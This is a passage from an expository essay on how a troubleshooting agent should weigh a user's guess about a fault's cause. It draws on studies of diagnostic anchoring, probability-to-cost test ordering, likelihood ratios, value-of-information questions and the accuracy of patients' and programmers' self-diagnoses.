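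In most of these studies, the suggestion came from another clinician. Martínez and Martínez discuss an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues in which the patient made the suggestion, as the owner does in the shop, and it still influenced the physicians' diagnoses. They criticise the experimenters for not recording what the physicians suspected beforehand, and propose that some participants write down their own hypotheses before hearing the patient's. An agent can do the same with very little extra work, and the owner can then see how much the guess changed the ranking.

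### When early suggestions helped

In two trials with British general practitioners, suggestions at the start of a consultation made the doctors more accurate. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), 297 doctors diagnosed nine simulated patients over the internet. Doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions were right 69% of the time, compared with 63% for doctors who saw no list. A third group gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of conditions they hadn't yet ruled out. That group was right 65% of the time, which was not reliably better than having no list.

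Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, repeated the test with actors as patients. Thirty-four doctors saw six patients with their usual records software and, on another day, six more with software that displayed such a list. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, and the doctors didn't order significantly more tests. The session with the list always came second, but the doctors didn't improve during either session, so practice probably doesn't explain the gain.

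These results are evidence against the claim that outside suggestions only cause bias. But the lists were very different from the owner's message. They named between 9 and 22 possibilities, and in the 2014 trial the right one was always among them. Such a list reminds the doctor of causes they would otherwise not consider, while "I think it's the cache" draws attention to a single cause that may be wrong. The lists are more like the ranking the agent should draw up for itself.

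Still, the doctors who saw their list late are a problem for the independent approach. They formed their own view before looking at anyone else's, roughly as its supporters recommend. They gained little from the list, possibly because they had already made up their minds.

*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) tested the hypothesis that early lists of suggested diagnoses help by making doctors less certain of their first idea, and so more willing to look further. Three online experiments with several hundred family doctors found no consistent effect of this kind. The cases were short and the doctors could ask for little or no extra information, so the experiments don't overturn the earlier trials.

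The doctors' initial certainty made a clear difference in all three experiments. In the second, each extra point of certainty on a ten-point scale cut the odds of changing the diagnosis by about a third. The more certain doctors also asked for less information and found more support for their first idea in findings the researchers had designed to be neutral.

A list could also entrench a doctor's first idea. Among doctors whose first diagnosis was the most likely one, 18% changed it when they saw no list, 9.4% when the list included that diagnosis, and 18.9% when Kourtidis and colleagues had removed it from the list. Comparing 18% with 9.4% wasn't the main test, but the difference between 9.4% and 18.9% is larger than chance would explain. Seeing their own idea on the list may have reassured the doctors that it was right. Similarly, if the shop's agent already suspects the cache and then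 reads the owner's message, it might stop looking sooner, although the owner's guess deserves only modest weight.

Kourtidis and colleagues also suspect that asking doctors for a diagnosis and a certainty rating early made them reluctant to change their minds. Writing down a diagnosis first could likewise make an agent anchor on its own hypothesis, the pool, instead of the user's, the cache. The remedy is presumably to list the possible causes, with a probability and a test for each, and to choose between them later. An agent that gives the pool a 40% probability, for example, has also recorded that the pool is probably not the cause.

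The case for blinding is therefore narrower than the simple comparison with second opinions suggests. None of these studies showed that blinding makes the final diagnosis more accurate. There is good evidence that a single wrong suggestion can mislead people who have to gather their own evidence, and some evidence that blinded judges make errors easier to notice. Whether these benefits justify blinding an agent depends on what it loses by being blinded.

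### What blinding costs

The pathologists lost little by working independently, because the first reader had no information beyond the slide they all saw. But the shop owner may know things the agent can't see, such as that doubling the pool made no difference, and an agent that isn't told this will waste its first test.

Blinding therefore has to remove the owner's conclusion and keep the observations, which is difficult when one sentence contains both, as in "I doubled the pool and nothing changed, so it must be the cache." Only the last six words need removing. A program could pass the rest to a second copy of the model, which would draw up its list without seeing the guess. Wu and colleagues had a language model make a similar separation in real bug reports. Cutting too much would deprive the agent of the most useful thing the owner wrote, and cutting too little would let the second copy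 work out the guess. Even a perfectly edited message reflects the owner's suspicion to some extent, because people who suspect the cache tend to mention what they noticed about it.

The time lost also depends on how long the agent waits before looking at the owner's guess. Listing possible causes first takes a minute or two, and the agent can then consider the guess before it runs any test. Waiting until the tests are finished takes far longer. Suppose the owner suspects a fraud filter that the payment provider switched on last week, and the agent hasn't thought of it. The agent would spend 80 minutes on the pool, the cache and the library before it learned about the filter.

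Most of the dermatopathologists in the study by Kerr and colleagues, when consulted by a colleague, look at the slides first and then read the earlier diagnosis before settling on their own diagnosis. Kerr and colleagues suggest a blind first review, followed by a discussion if the two diagnoses differ. In the shop example, the agent would rank the pool as the most likely cause, then see that the owner had named the cache and ask why. The owner might mention an outdated price on a customer's receipt, which should move the cache to the top of the list, or might say only that the cache was to blame last time.

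## The case for ordering tests by probability and cost

Once the agent has ranked the causes and heard the owner's guess, it has to choose a first test. In the third approach, the agent uses the guess to adjust the probability of each cause, then weighs that probability against the cost of testing for it.

Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse worked out this approach for broken machines in *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (1994). They look for the plan with the lowest expected cost, and they define an observation's *value of information* as the amount it lowers the expected cost of the repair that follows.

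Suppose the figures in the shop example are slightly different. After a closer look at the logs, the agent gives the cache a 15% probability of being at fault, the pool 50% and the library 35%. For now, it leaves out "something else" and treats these three as the only possible causes. The cache check takes 15 minutes because the agent has to look at successful orders as well as failed ones. The pool check takes 10 minutes, and the library test takes 20 because the agent can now replay a large batch of recorded orders.

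### Why the best order follows probability divided by cost

Suppose the agent checks the pool first and must decide what to check second. If it tests the library second, it can skip the 15-minute cache check whenever the library is at fault, which is 35% of the time. This saves 0.35 × 15 = 5.25 minutes on average. If it checks the cache second, it can skip the 20-minute library test 15% of the time, which saves 0.15 × 20 = 3 minutes on average. The agent should therefore test the library second.

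The same comparison works for any two neighbouring tests. Call the causes A and B, with probabilities p(A) and p(B) and test costs c(A) and c(B). Swapping the two tests makes no difference to the others, because the agent runs the earlier ones anyway and reaches the later ones only if it has ruled out both A and B. Testing A before B saves p(A) × c(B) on average, and testing B before A saves p(B) × c(A). So A should go first when

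p(A) × c(B) > p(B) × c(A), which is the same as p(A) / c(A) > p(B) / c(B).

If a test with a lower probability-to-cost ratio comes directly before one with a higher ratio, swapping them makes the plan cheaper. The cheapest plan therefore orders tests from highest ratio to lowest, which is the *probability-to-cost rule*. Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013) proved the rule this way in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, a 1988 conference paper that is now online. Lín (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: Hardness of Approximation*, traces the rule to work by Smith in 1956 and Bellman in 1957.

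In the shop, the ratio of probability to testing time is 5% per minute for the pool, 1.75% for the library and 1% for the cache. Testing in that order takes 22.25 minutes on average. The agent always spends 10 minutes on the pool, then another 20 on the library in half of all cases and another 15 on the cache in 15% of cases.

Kalagnanam and Henrion compared the rule with the advice of two experienced motorcycle mechanics. For each of five symptoms, the mechanics recommended an order of tests and estimated how likely each fault was and how long it took to check. By the mechanics' own estimates, following the rule would have cut the expected time to a diagnosis by 14% on average. For an engine that idled badly, one mechanic put an air leak third on the list, despite estimating that it was twice as likely as the first fault and just as quick to check. Reordering the tests cut the expected time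 from 50 minutes to 32.

These savings come from calculations, and nobody timed a real repair. The mechanics may also have had aims other than speed. When Kalagnanam and Henrion showed them the results, one accepted the new order, but the other preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine.

Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse tested an approximate version of the rule on 1,000 simulated cars that wouldn't start. With it, the average repair cost $154, compared with $298 for a fixed order that began with the parts cheapest to inspect, and $457 for a random order. A mechanic who knew the fault in advance would have spent $127. But the test favoured their method because the simulation and the repair planner used the same probabilities.

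### What the rule assumes

The proof assumes that there is exactly one fault, that every test gives the right answer, and that the cost of a test doesn't depend on what the agent has already done. It also assumes that the agent runs the last test even after ruling out everything else.

The last assumption matters in the shop. If the agent were willing to blame the library after ruling out the other two causes, it could skip the 20-minute library test. Checking the pool and then the cache would take 17.5 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the pool and then the library, so the cache would move up to second place. But this shortcut is safe only if the list of causes is complete. Breese and Heckerman cover unlisted causes with a single "all other" fault, which a service call repairs at a fixed price. The shop's equivalent might be a call to the developer.

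These assumptions suit machines better than patients. Kalagnanam and Henrion point out that a mechanic usually keeps testing until they find the faulty part, so only the cost of testing matters. A doctor may have to stop while still unsure, and a wrong diagnosis has its own cost. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich (2011), in *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies*, therefore add the cost of misdiagnosis to the cost of tests. If tests cost far less than mistakes, the best policy is to run them all, and if mistakes cost far less than tests, to run none. The choice is hardest when the two costs are similar. The shop is more like the motorcycle than a patient, but its failures are intermittent, which makes its tests less certain.

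### Adding the user's hypothesis

The guess affects the order of tests through its likelihood ratio, L, which changes the odds of a cache fault from 0.15 : 0.85 to 0.15 × L : 0.85. The pool and the library keep the same odds relative to each other, provided the guess doesn't favour either of them. The cache has become L times more likely relative to the pool, so it should go first when L × 0.15 / 15 is greater than 0.50 / 10. In general, the user's cause should go ahead of a rival when

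L > (rival's prior / named cause's prior) × (named cause's test cost / rival's test cost).

The threshold is (0.50 / 0.15) × (15 / 10) = 5 for the pool and 1.75 for the library, so the cache goes first only if L is greater than 5. If L is between 1.75 and 5, the guess moves the cache from last place to second.

| L | Probability of a cache fault | Average time, cache first | Average time, pool first |
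|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30.5 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| 2 | 26% | 28.5 minutes | 24.6 minutes |
| 5 | 47% | 24.7 minutes | 24.7 minutes |
| 8 | 59% | 22.6 minutes | 24.8 minutes |

At L = 5, the cache is the most likely cause, at 47% against 31% for the pool, but checking it takes 50% longer, so the agent can start with either. An agent that always starts with the most likely cause would check the cache first as soon as L passed 3.3, which is too early because the pool is the better first check until L reaches 5.

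If the cache check takes only 2 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.67, so the agent should check the cache first even at L = 1, when the guess tells it nothing. Starting with the user's idea and calculating the best order then lead to the same first test.

The threshold for L is higher when a test can miss the fault. If the cache check detects only 80% of cache faults, the agent should multiply the cache's probability by 0.8 before dividing by the test's cost, and L then has to be above 6.25.

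The cost of a test can include the risk of offending the user. *A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Bayesian-Network Troubleshooters* (Skaanning, 2013) describes a system for diagnosing printer faults at Hewlett-Packard. The experts who supply its knowledge rate each step for time, money, risk and potential insult to the user. Experienced users, for example, may not like being told to check that the printer is on.

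A shop owner might be more offended if the agent ignores the cache. If the agent counts that annoyance as two extra minutes of work whenever it starts elsewhere, the threshold falls from 5 to about 3.2. The calculation can therefore include the benefit of keeping the owner cooperative, though somebody has to decide how many minutes the owner's goodwill is worth.

### What an answer to "why do you think so?" is worth

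The agent may not know whether the owner has seen something or is only guessing. Suppose the agent thinks L = 8 and L = 2 are equally likely after the owner names the cache. Without more information, its best plan is to check the pool first, which takes 24.7 minutes on average.

Suppose the agent asks, "Why do you think so?", and the answer settles which value of L is right. At L = 8 it will check the cache first and need 22.6 minutes on average, and at L = 2 it will check the pool first and need 24.6. The average of the two is 23.6 minutes, so the answer saves about 1.1 minutes.

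That is enough to justify a short question but not a long wait for the reply. The answer is useful only because it can change the order of the tests. If the agent were choosing between L = 8 and L = 6, it would check the cache first either way, so the answer wouldn't help. It also wouldn't help if the cache check took only 2 minutes, because the agent should then just run the check.

An answer is worth more when the owner's reasons could be either very good or very bad. The owner might have a customer's receipt with an outdated price, which would justify an L of perhaps 50, or no reason at all, which would make L equal to 1. If the two cases are equally likely, the answer is worth about 4.1 minutes.

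The reply can lose this value if the agent starts work while waiting for it. If the agent checks the pool and finds nothing wrong, the cache comes next whether L is 8 or 2, so the reply no longer affects the order. The reply would still help if it contained other information, such as that somebody had already installed the old library version and orders had kept failing.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this kind of calculation into language-model agents. The agent estimates how likely each possibility is, simulates answers to several questions, and asks the most valuable one if its expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user. In one experiment, the agent had to guess an animal or, starting from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient, identify one of 15 diseases. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points as a correct animal, and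 the agent asked more questions when the stakes were higher. Across all tasks, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It did worse when the burden assigned to each question was very high, and the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent consider acting at once and being corrected afterwards. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the agent asked fewer questions, because it could often learn just as much from a correction. Ordinary reasoning models didn't make this adjustment, and they asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. In these tasks, the agent was uncertain about what the user wanted, whereas the shop's agent needs to find out what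 the owner knows. The results suggest that an agent may need an explicit calculation to ask at the right time, but they don't show how well such a calculation would work for diagnosis.

### When the user and the agent have read the same log

Multiplying the odds by L is correct only if the guess adds something to what the agent already knows. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013, first published in 1991), Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton multiply likelihood ratios this way, assuming that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, which means that if you already knew the true cause, one piece of evidence wouldn't help you predict another.

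Suppose the log contains a warning about slow responses from the cache. Such warnings are eight times as common when the cache is at fault, and the owner, who knows nothing else about the problem, names the cache whenever one appears. For an agent that hasn't read the log, the guess has L = 8. But this agent has read it, and its 15% estimate already accounts for the warning, so the guess has L = 1. If the agent multiplies by 8 anyway, it will think the cache is 59% likely to be at fault and check it first, which raises the average time it needs from 22.25 minutes to 30.5.

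The agent therefore has to estimate how much more likely the owner would be to name the cache if it were at fault than if it were not, *given these logs*. This is another reason to ask why the owner suspects it. "I saw the warning" adds almost nothing, while "a customer sent me a receipt with last week's price" is new evidence and deserves its full weight. Many reasons will fall in between. If the owner read the warning but also remembers a similar failure last spring, only the memory should count.

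The same mistake can happen in the opposite order. If an agent raises the probability that the cache is at fault because of the user's guess, and then finds the warning that prompted the guess, it must not count the warning again.

### Several faults, shared work and damaging checks

The rule needs only a small change if several parts can fail independently. *A polynomial algorithm for computing the optimal repair strategy* (Srinivas, 2013) covers the case where a repairer fixes one part at a time until the whole system works. The best order then depends on each part's odds of being broken divided by the cost of dealing with it. If the shop's figures described independent faults, the cache would need an L of more than 8.5 to go first, so a guess with L = 8 would no longer be enough.

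The shop's faults may not be independent, since a faulty library version could drain the pool. Some of the 50% that the agent gave the pool may then belong to the library. Srinivas notes that finding the best plan for multiple faults is intractable in general, meaning the computation quickly becomes too large as the number of parts grows.

The cost of a test can also depend on which tests the agent has already run. Suppose the cache check and the library test both need a working copy of the shop. The cost of making the copy falls on whichever test the agent runs first, so neither test has a fixed cost. *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information* (2012) groups such tests into clusters and adds a cost for opening each cluster. The agent may then do best to finish several tests on the copy before returning to the live shop, even if one of them has a poor ratio on its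 own.

Some checks have drawbacks besides the time they take. Emptying the cache might take one minute, which would give it a ratio of 15% per minute and put it ahead of everything else, even if the owner's guess were worthless. But it would also erase the outdated prices, and the agent would then have to wait for enough orders to show whether the failures had stopped. Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse make their program discard any earlier observation that a repair could have changed. The agent should do the same with its notes on failed orders, and it should count the loss of that evidence against emptying the cache when it decides which check to run first.

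A formula in the paper by Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton gives a rough way to decide when such an action is justified. If acting wrongly does harm C and acting rightly brings benefit B, the probability of being right has to be above C / (C + B). For example, if emptying a healthy cache does as much harm as losing 40 minutes of work, and emptying a faulty one saves 10 minutes, the agent should be more than 80% sure before it acts. Reaching 80% from 15% takes an L of about 23, far more than an unexplained guess is likely to deserve. If the action can't be undone, the agent also needs the owner's permission, however high the probability.

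### Tests that divide the causes, and plans that look only one step ahead

Each test so far has checked one cause, but some of the best tests divide the causes into groups. Suppose the error codes show whether an order failed before or after the shop contacted the payment provider. If it failed afterwards, the library is at fault. Otherwise, the fault is in the cache or the pool. If checking the codes takes 3 minutes, doing it first reduces the average time from 22.25 to 18.75 minutes when the guess is worthless, and from 22.6 to 21.3 when L = 8. So the best first step may be to narrow down the causes before checking the one that the user or the agent favours.

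Breese and Heckerman studied a system for diagnosing printer problems. Checking the parts in the best order, starting with whether the network printer was switched on, took an expected 13.62 minutes. Trying to print locally first, which shows whether the fault is in the computer or the network, reduced this to 12.98 minutes, including the time to change the settings and restore them.

Planning becomes much harder once the agent can choose among tests like these, because each result can lead to a different plan. According to Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, a device with only five parts and three possible observations has nearly 340,000 possible endings. Their program therefore looks one step ahead. It compares the cost of following the probability-to-cost rule immediately with the cost of making one observation first and then following the rule, and it repeats this comparison after every step.

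This shortcut can miss observations that are useful only in combination. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, point out that it may take several observations to change a decision. Suppose the guess is worth L = 3 and the agent could ask the owner two further questions. A favourable answer to either would raise L to 4.5, and two would raise it to 6.75. Unfavourable answers would lower it only slightly. An agent that considers the questions one at a time will ask neither, because neither alone can take L past 5, although together they could put the cache first. As a partial remedy, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton suggest ranking the observations by value and then calculating what the best two are worth together, then the best three, and so on.

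Looking only one step ahead seems to do more harm in some cases than in others. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich found that a systematic search usually produced better plans than several short-sighted methods on five standard diagnostic data sets. But Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton cite an earlier study in which looking one step ahead hardly reduced a program's accuracy in diagnosing congenital heart disease.

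Lín proved that even a nearly optimal plan can be too hard to compute. When one repair can fix several faults, or when faults depend on each other, no fast method can guarantee a plan that costs less than four times the minimum unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP. When one repair can fix several faults, always choosing the step with the best current ratio guarantees a cost of at most four times the minimum. If the agent can also ask diagnostic questions, no fast method can guarantee a cost within any fixed multiple of the minimum.

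These results are about the worst cases as the number of faults grows. The shop has three suspected causes, which can be tested in only six orders, so a computer can easily compare them all. For an agent with a short list of causes, the difficulty is finding the right numbers for the calculation.

### If nobody knows the likelihood ratio

Critics can fairly object that L is almost never known. The agent may not have dealt with this owner before, evidence on how often users are right is limited, and language models don't reliably update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. An average of 22.6 minutes is therefore less exact than it looks, because it depends on a guess at L.

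Supporters can reply that the agent only has to judge whether L is above the threshold, which may be easier to do by considering how often the owner is right. Suppose the owner always blames one of the three causes, is equally accurate for each, and is as likely to pick one wrong cause as the other. An L of 5 then means being right about 71% of the time. An owner who is right 60% of the time has an L of 3, which isn't enough to put the cache first. With ten possible causes, the same 60% would give an L of 13.5, because the wrong guesses would be spread over nine causes. An owner who chooses among many causes therefore deserves more weight than one who is right equally often when choosing among a few.

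Mistakes near the threshold also waste little time. If L is really 4 and the agent thinks it is 6, checking the cache first wastes about one minute. Mistaking a weak guess (L = 2) for a strong one (L = 8) wastes 3.9 minutes, and the opposite mistake wastes 2.2 minutes. In many cases the threshold is so high or so low that a rough estimate of L is enough. For example, almost any guess justifies a 2-minute look at the cache, but the agent should rarely empty it on a busy day because of a guess the user hasn't explained.

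Some evidence suggests that rough estimates are good enough. Kalagnanam and Henrion found that the rule kept its advantage over the mechanics' own orders even when the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 2.5. In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) added large random errors to the probabilities in a program for diagnosing liver and bile diseases. On average, this only slightly lowered the probability the program assigned to the correct diagnosis. One reason they give is that, with plenty of evidence, the correct probabilities are often close to 0 or 1, so moderate errors don't change them much.

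That explanation is less reassuring for the shop, where the agent has to choose its first test with little evidence. The program was also more sensitive to errors in how strongly a disease produces a symptom than to errors in how common the disease is. L corresponds to the strength of a symptom, since it describes how strongly a cache fault leads the owner to name the cache. Henrion and colleagues also measured diagnostic accuracy rather than the order of tests, which is what the shop's agent has to choose.

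The agent's own priors may be as unreliable as its estimate of L. If the pool is half as likely relative to the cache as the agent thinks, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5. The mechanics in Kalagnanam and Henrion's study disagreed sharply about which faults were most common, probably because those at dealerships saw mostly new motorcycles and those in garages saw older ones. Similarly, an agent may know how online shops usually fail but not how this one does. The owner may be able to help with that too, so asking "Which of these has gone wrong before?" could be more useful than asking "Why do you think it's the cache?"

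## How often users are right, and what signals it

The three positions differ first on how reliable a user's guess is. Researchers have measured how often programmers are right about faults in code and patients about common infections. Apparently nobody has measured this for people like the shop owner, who run a system that somebody else wrote.

### Programmers' first guesses

In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) asked 20 people on a graduate software course, many of them working developers, to debug three short web programs. The programs came from Stack Overflow, so each had a fault that a programmer had already needed help with. Participants wrote down their hypotheses in three stages. They could first use the faulty program but not see its code, then read the code but not run it, and finally edit and run it.

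Without help, participants had 27 hypotheses in the first stage, and only 3 (11%) were right. By the second stage 9 of 35 were right, and by the end 15 of 38 (39%) were. These figures count individual hypotheses. Participants had found the right cause by the end of 15 of the 20 unaided sessions, often after also writing down a wrong one.

Like the participants in the first stage, the shop owner can see the failure but not the code. The 11% is probably too low for such an owner, though, because Alaboudi and LaToza marked answers strictly. If a program passed the wrong kind of value to a library, they counted "a third party library" as too vague. They would probably have marked "I think it's the cache" wrong too, even if the cache was at fault. On the other hand, their programs were all under 50 lines, and a web shop has many more places where a fault could be.

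Programmers are much better at diagnosing faults once they have investigated. Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, gave 12 practitioners 27 real faults from two widely used programs, with a bug report and a failing test for each. The practitioners averaged 32 minutes per diagnosis, and about 85% of them gave essentially the same explanation for a given fault. This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the researchers built their reference diagnoses from the participants' own answers, but people working separately are unlikely to agree so often on a wrong explanation.

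The two groups differed in skill and worked on different programs, so the gap between 11% and 85% has several causes. One must be how much work each person did before guessing, and the owner's message doesn't show whether the owner glanced at an error page or spent an evening testing.

### Patients with a familiar illness and patients with a confusing one

In *Patient-Initiated Treatment of Uncomplicated Recurrent Urinary Tract Infections in Young Women*, Gupta, Hooton and colleagues (2001) followed 172 women, mostly university students, who had had at least two urinary infections in the past year. When a woman recognised the symptoms, she collected a urine sample and started antibiotics. Over the following months, 88 of the women reported 172 infections, and the laboratory confirmed 144 (84%).

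Women who suspect a vaginal yeast infection are often wrong. In Roy, Caillouette and colleagues' *Improving Appropriate Use of Antifungal Medications* (2003), 51 of 88 women with vaginal symptoms thought they had one, and 22 of the 51 (43%) were right. Another 13 had a different infection, which antifungal medicine wouldn't cure, and the examination found no infection in the other 16. The company behind a home test for such symptoms paid for the study and had an interest in showing that unaided guesses are poor. But another study, summarised in Walling's *Tips from Other Journals*, similarly found that only about half of the women who treated themselves for yeast would have received appropriate treatment.

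A woman with frequent urinary infections can compare her symptoms with earlier episodes that a doctor has confirmed. A yeast infection is harder to recognise because other infections also cause itching and discharge. The shop's problem looks more like the yeast infection, since any of the three suspected faults can make an occasional order fail. If the same failure had happened last spring and somebody had traced it to the cache, the owner would be more like the woman with frequent urinary infections. This is only an analogy, and the medical percentages don't apply to shops.

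They don't carry over to most of medicine either. *Accuracy of self-diagnosis in conditions commonly managed in primary care* (McLellan, Heneghan and colleagues, 2023) found 18 eligible studies that compared patients' diagnoses with a clinician's or a laboratory's, all on vaginal infections, skin conditions or HIV.

### From accuracy to likelihood ratio

An accuracy rate can't replace the likelihood ratio, L, in the agent's calculation, because accuracy also depends on how common the cause is. If the cache caused 70% of the shop's faults, an owner who always blamed it would be right 70% of the time, but L would still be 1.

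The pattern is similar for urinary infections. In *Toward A Simple Diagnostic Index for Acute Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infections*, Knottnerus, Geerlings and colleagues (2013) studied 196 Dutch women with painful or frequent urination. Of the 164 who thought they had an infection, 114 (70%) were right, but 120 of all 196 women (61%) had one. Among those 120, 95% thought they had an infection, compared with 66% of the 76 women without one, so L is 95% / 66%, or about 1.4.

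In the yeast study, 22 of the 28 women who had a yeast infection guessed that they had one (79%), and so did 29 of the 60 who didn't (48%), which gives a likelihood ratio (L) of about 1.6. The women who guessed yeast were right 43% of the time (22 of 51), but by this measure their guess was about as strong as evidence as one that was right 70% of the time.

Converting the 84% for recurrent urinary infections into L takes an extra assumption, because Gupta and colleagues tested urine only from women who thought they were infected. Bent, Nallamothu and colleagues (2002), in *Does This Woman Have an Acute Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infection?*, assumed that the other 84 women had no infection. On that assumption, the women noticed all 144 infections and also reported an infection in 28 of the 112 cases without one, so L is 100% / 25% = 4.

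| Guess | Right when named | Share of the group with the condition | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection, women with frequent infections (Gupta and colleagues) | 84% | 56% (assumed) | 4.0 |
| Urinary infection, women with urinary symptoms (Knottnerus and colleagues) | 70% | 61% | 1.4 |
| Yeast infection, women with vaginal symptoms (Roy and colleagues) | 43% | 32% | 1.6 |

The L of 4.0 is probably too high. Of the 84 untested women, 20 had no symptoms to diagnose, and leaving them out lowers L to 3.3. The other 64 had mild symptoms that went away. If a quarter of them had an infection that cleared up by itself, L falls to 2.4. Even an L of 4 wouldn't make the cache a more likely cause than the pool in the previous section's example, where the threshold was 5.

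If there are 20 equally likely causes, the same conversion turns the programmers' 11% into an L of about 2.3. So a guess that is usually wrong can still more than double the odds of the cause it names.

A user's observations may be more informative than the conclusion they draw from them. Bent and colleagues report that painful and frequent urination without vaginal discharge or irritation had an L of 24.6 in one study, far above the 4.0 for self-diagnosis. But that study included women with vaginal complaints, which made the combination look more distinctive than it would among women who all have urinary symptoms. In Medina-Bombardó and Jover-Palmer's review, *Does clinical examination aid in the diagnosis of urinary tract infections* (2011), painful urination alone had an L of 1.09 in such women. A symptom that nearly every patient has doesn't help with diagnosis, but several symptoms together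 may, so the agent should ask the owner for everything they noticed, not only why they suspect the cache.

### What pair programming adds

In pair programming, two people work on the same code at one computer, much as a user and an agent work on the same fault. One partner suggests an explanation and the other accepts or disputes it. Most research on pair programming has measured speed, code quality or learning, and very little has measured whether pairs find the right cause of a fault.

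In *The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming*, Chong and Hurlbutt (2007) observed professional pairs in two teams over four months. The partners usually thought through a problem together, instead of one typing while the other planned. Differences in expertise strongly affected how they talked, and control of the keyboard influenced their decisions. An agent always has the keyboard, so its own suspicions may prevail more often than they should, even when the owner knows more about the shop.

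Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues (2007) compared pairs with individuals in *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise*, an experiment with 295 professional consultants. Pairs weren't more accurate overall. On the more complex of two systems, they produced 48% more correct solutions, but the gain was mainly among junior programmers. The tasks were changes to working software, so solving them correctly didn't require diagnosing a fault.

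Comparisons with AI assistants have the same limitation. In *Is GitHub Copilot a Substitute for Human Pair-programming?* (2022), Imai had 21 participants program with a human partner and with Copilot, which then mostly suggested the next lines of code. They added more lines with Copilot but later deleted more of them. Line counts don't show which partner was better at finding faults, and today's agents do far more than Copilot did in 2022.

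Alaboudi and LaToza watched recordings of a developer who was livestreaming his work and couldn't get a face-detection program to compile. He spent about 20 minutes on wrong ideas from Stack Overflow. Then two viewers suggested that he hadn't linked the program to an image library correctly, and a three-word search led him to the fix. One case can't show how often people who are only watching find a cause the developer missed.

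### Tests and reproductions

The agent can't measure this owner's L, but it can look for signs of it in the message. The best sign is the result of a test that could have gone against the user's hypothesis. The next best are a reliable way to reproduce the fault, a record of confirmed guesses, and an explanation of how the suspected cause produces the failure. Technical vocabulary, a job title and a confident tone are much weaker signs. No study has compared all of these, so any ranking is partly a judgement.

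Ordinary people can provide excellent evidence with a good test. McLellan and colleagues pooled nine studies in which people tested themselves for HIV with a mouth swab and read the result unsupervised. The users detected 92.8% of infections and got a false alarm in only 0.2% of cases without one, which makes L about 460. That figure is very uncertain because false alarms were so rare, but L would still be about 100 at the upper end of the false-alarm rate's margin of error. The same review includes a home kit for yeast infections that detected 18% of cases and gave a false alarm in 11% of people without one. Its L is about 1.6, no better than the unaided guesses in Roy and colleagues' study.

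For the shop, this means the agent should ask what the owner did and saw. "I compared the price on a failed order with the database, and they were different" describes a useful test, unlike "I looked at the site and the prices seemed old."

A test can also improve the guess that follows it. The women in Roy and colleagues' study used a paper strip to measure their vaginal acidity, which can point to a bacterial infection, and then decided what to do. Among the 50 whose reading was normal, 16 of the 23 with yeast chose an antifungal medicine, compared with 5 of the 27 without yeast. Their choice had an L of about 3.8, compared with 1.6 for the guesses all 88 women had made beforehand. The numbers are small, and the instructions that came with the strip may have helped as much as the reading.

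The test users mention most often may be a repair that seemed to work, such as "I emptied the cache and it stopped", but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In Böhme and colleagues' experiment, 282 of the 290 repairs made the failing test pass, but only 182 were correct. If all the correct repairs passed, so did 100 of the 108 incorrect ones, which gives passing the test a likelihood ratio of only 1.08. Participants had been asked to make the test pass, so a high pass rate was expected. Most of the incorrect repairs broke something else, which can happen even when the diagnosis is right, but 19 removed a symptom and left the cause in place. A user who empties the cache and sees no failures for an hour may have done the same.

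Reproducing a fault isn't enough to find its cause. Participants in Alaboudi and LaToza's first stage could run the program and watch it fail, and 89% of their hypotheses were still wrong. They did better when they could also read and change the code, although by then they had also had more time. A reproduction is most useful when the user has found a condition that turns the failure on and off. Suppose the owner writes, "If I change a price and order straight away, it fails every time." Normally only one order in fifty fails, so five failures in a row would almost never happen by chance. The cache is then a strong suspect, though other code that handles price changes could be the cause.

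### Track record and experience

An owner who says "I've seen this before" may not have diagnosed the problem correctly before, and the medical studies give little support to experience alone. Gupta and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of past infections between women who were right and women who were wrong, though all of them had had at least two in the past year. Knottnerus and colleagues expected a woman's suspicion to mean more if she had had an infection before, but their data didn't support this. In the study Walling summarises, women whom a clinician had previously diagnosed with a yeast infection were no better at recognising one.

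Among programmers, experience seems to help a little. In Alaboudi and LaToza's study, each extra year of professional work raised the odds of fixing a fault by about 14%, and people who scored higher on a short test of the relevant technology tended to do better. Fixing a fault is an imperfect measure of diagnosing it, since in 6 of the 20 failed sessions the participant had identified the right cause.

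A record of past guesses is more useful because the agent can calculate L directly from it, as long as it includes the times the owner wrongly blamed the cache. Suppose the shop has had 20 faults, 5 of them in the cache. The owner blamed the cache for 4 of those 5 and for 3 of the other 15. L is then 80% / 20% = 4, even though the owner was right only 4 of the 7 times they blamed the cache.

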